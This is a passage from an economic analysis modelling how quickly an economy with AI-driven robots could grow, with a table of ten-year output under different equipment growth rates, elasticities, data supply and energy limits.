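With a delay of one year, growth is 49 per cent when a is 0.8 and 161 per cent when a is 8, so equipment that reproduces ten times as fast makes the economy grow only 3.3 times as fast. To keep accelerating, the economy would also have to shorten its delays.

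Changing production methods could bring a more modest gain. Today's factories save labour because it is expensive, but Binder calculates that robots and compute would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the present wage. An old steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could then be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and much more machinery. Better-managed plants, cheaper short-lived equipment and factories without offices would also help. Together these changes could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. The gain from using more labour relies on extrapolating from estimates of σ that are based on small changes in wages.

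### Do recordings grow only as fast as robots?

None of these calculations includes data. Binder's robots can do every job without further training, and MacAskill and Moorhouse treat robot control as a problem that better algorithms and more AI will solve. If robots instead have to learn from recordings, equipment can double every year only once firms have enough recordings.

The usable recordings a fleet makes each year depend on the number of robots, the hours each one works and the share of those hours worth keeping. A firm that runs its robots around the clock instead of 40 hours a week can collect 4.2 times as much, but it can make that gain only once. After that, the yearly supply grows with the fleet. When they estimate how quickly robots will improve, Davidson and Hadshar similarly assume that twice as many robots provide twice as much opportunity to gather data and run experiments.

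Widespread robots should produce an enormous amount of data. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. If each worked 8,000 hours a year, they could record 160 billion hours of work, though much of it would show the same few movements. With the exponent of 0.2 that Farboodi and colleagues use, a thousand times as much data makes machines only about four times as productive.

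The data shortage is likely to be worst at the beginning, when firms still have to pay people to produce training data and the number of recordings grows only as fast as firms hire operators. Simulation and human video could help most at this stage.

Cameras worn by workers could also supply training data for robots, and a firm can buy cameras much faster than it can build a robot fleet. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI could use such cameras to monitor manual workers and give them advice, which might be profitable even if robots never arrived.

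### Ten years with three inputs

A simple model shows how much these growth rates matter. It combines compute, data and equipment in one CES formula with equal weights. Output and all three inputs start at 1. Compute doubles every seven months, the rate Epoch AI estimated in January 2026, so it grows 145,000-fold over ten years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports a similar rate, with the world's AI compute tripling during 2025.

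The table shows output after ten years under three growth paths for equipment. In the slowest, equipment doubles every ten years, which is still faster than US capital grew in 2025. In the fastest, it doubles every year. The middle path follows Binder's transition, in which the first doubling takes four years, the second takes two, and each later one takes a year. Data grow in proportion to equipment in all three.

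| | Equipment doubles every ten years | Middle path | Equipment doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and data | 2 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Output at σ = 0.4 | 2.6 | 84 | 1,340 |
| Output at σ = 1 | 83 | 840 | 5,330 |
| Output at σ = 2 | 16,300 | 17,500 | 21,900 |

Switching from the slowest to the fastest equipment growth raises output 512-fold at σ = 0.4 and 64-fold at σ = 1. Raising σ from 0.4 to 1 has a smaller effect, increasing output 4-fold to 32-fold. Among complements, the exact value of σ matters even less. At σ = 0.8, output would be 9 with slow equipment growth and about 3,000 with fast growth, only two to three and a half times as much as at σ = 0.4.

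Raising σ still produces the largest change in the table. With slow equipment growth, an increase from 0.4 to 2 raises output more than 6,000-fold, because the economy can then grow almost entirely through compute.

However, compute could hardly grow 145,000-fold while the number of power plants and chip factories only doubled. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to its *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. These trends suggest that computing capacity per unit of power doubles about every 23 months.

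Suppose that trend continues and the power available to data centres grows in proportion to equipment. With slow equipment, compute then grows only 71-fold in ten years, and output at σ = 2 reaches 14 instead of 16,300.

In this version, final output is 1.3 times the equipment stock at σ = 0.4, 3.3 times at σ = 1 and 7 times at σ = 2. Raising σ from 0.4 to 2 therefore increases output about fivefold, while the growth of equipment increases it 512-fold at every σ. Data centres could partly avoid this limit by taking power from other users. If they increased their share of the supply 20-fold, output with slow equipment and σ = 2 would reach about 180.

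Letting data grow independently of equipment raises output less when σ is low. At σ = 0.4 with slow equipment, even unlimited data would raise output only from 2.6 to 4.2. The economy might get most of that gain without simulation, because robots keep adding to the stock of recordings even when the fleet barely grows. If the economy began with one year's recordings and kept every recording, its data would grow 15-fold in ten years, and output would reach 4.0. At σ = 1, output with slow equipment would rise much more, from 83 to about 3,500, if simulation let data grow as fast as compute in the original version of the model.

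The fastest path may also be impossible to sustain for ten years. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the energy people produce equals about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If all equipment grew 1,024-fold and each machine used as much energy as today, the economy would need energy equal to about 10 per cent of that sunlight. The middle path would need about 0.6 per cent.
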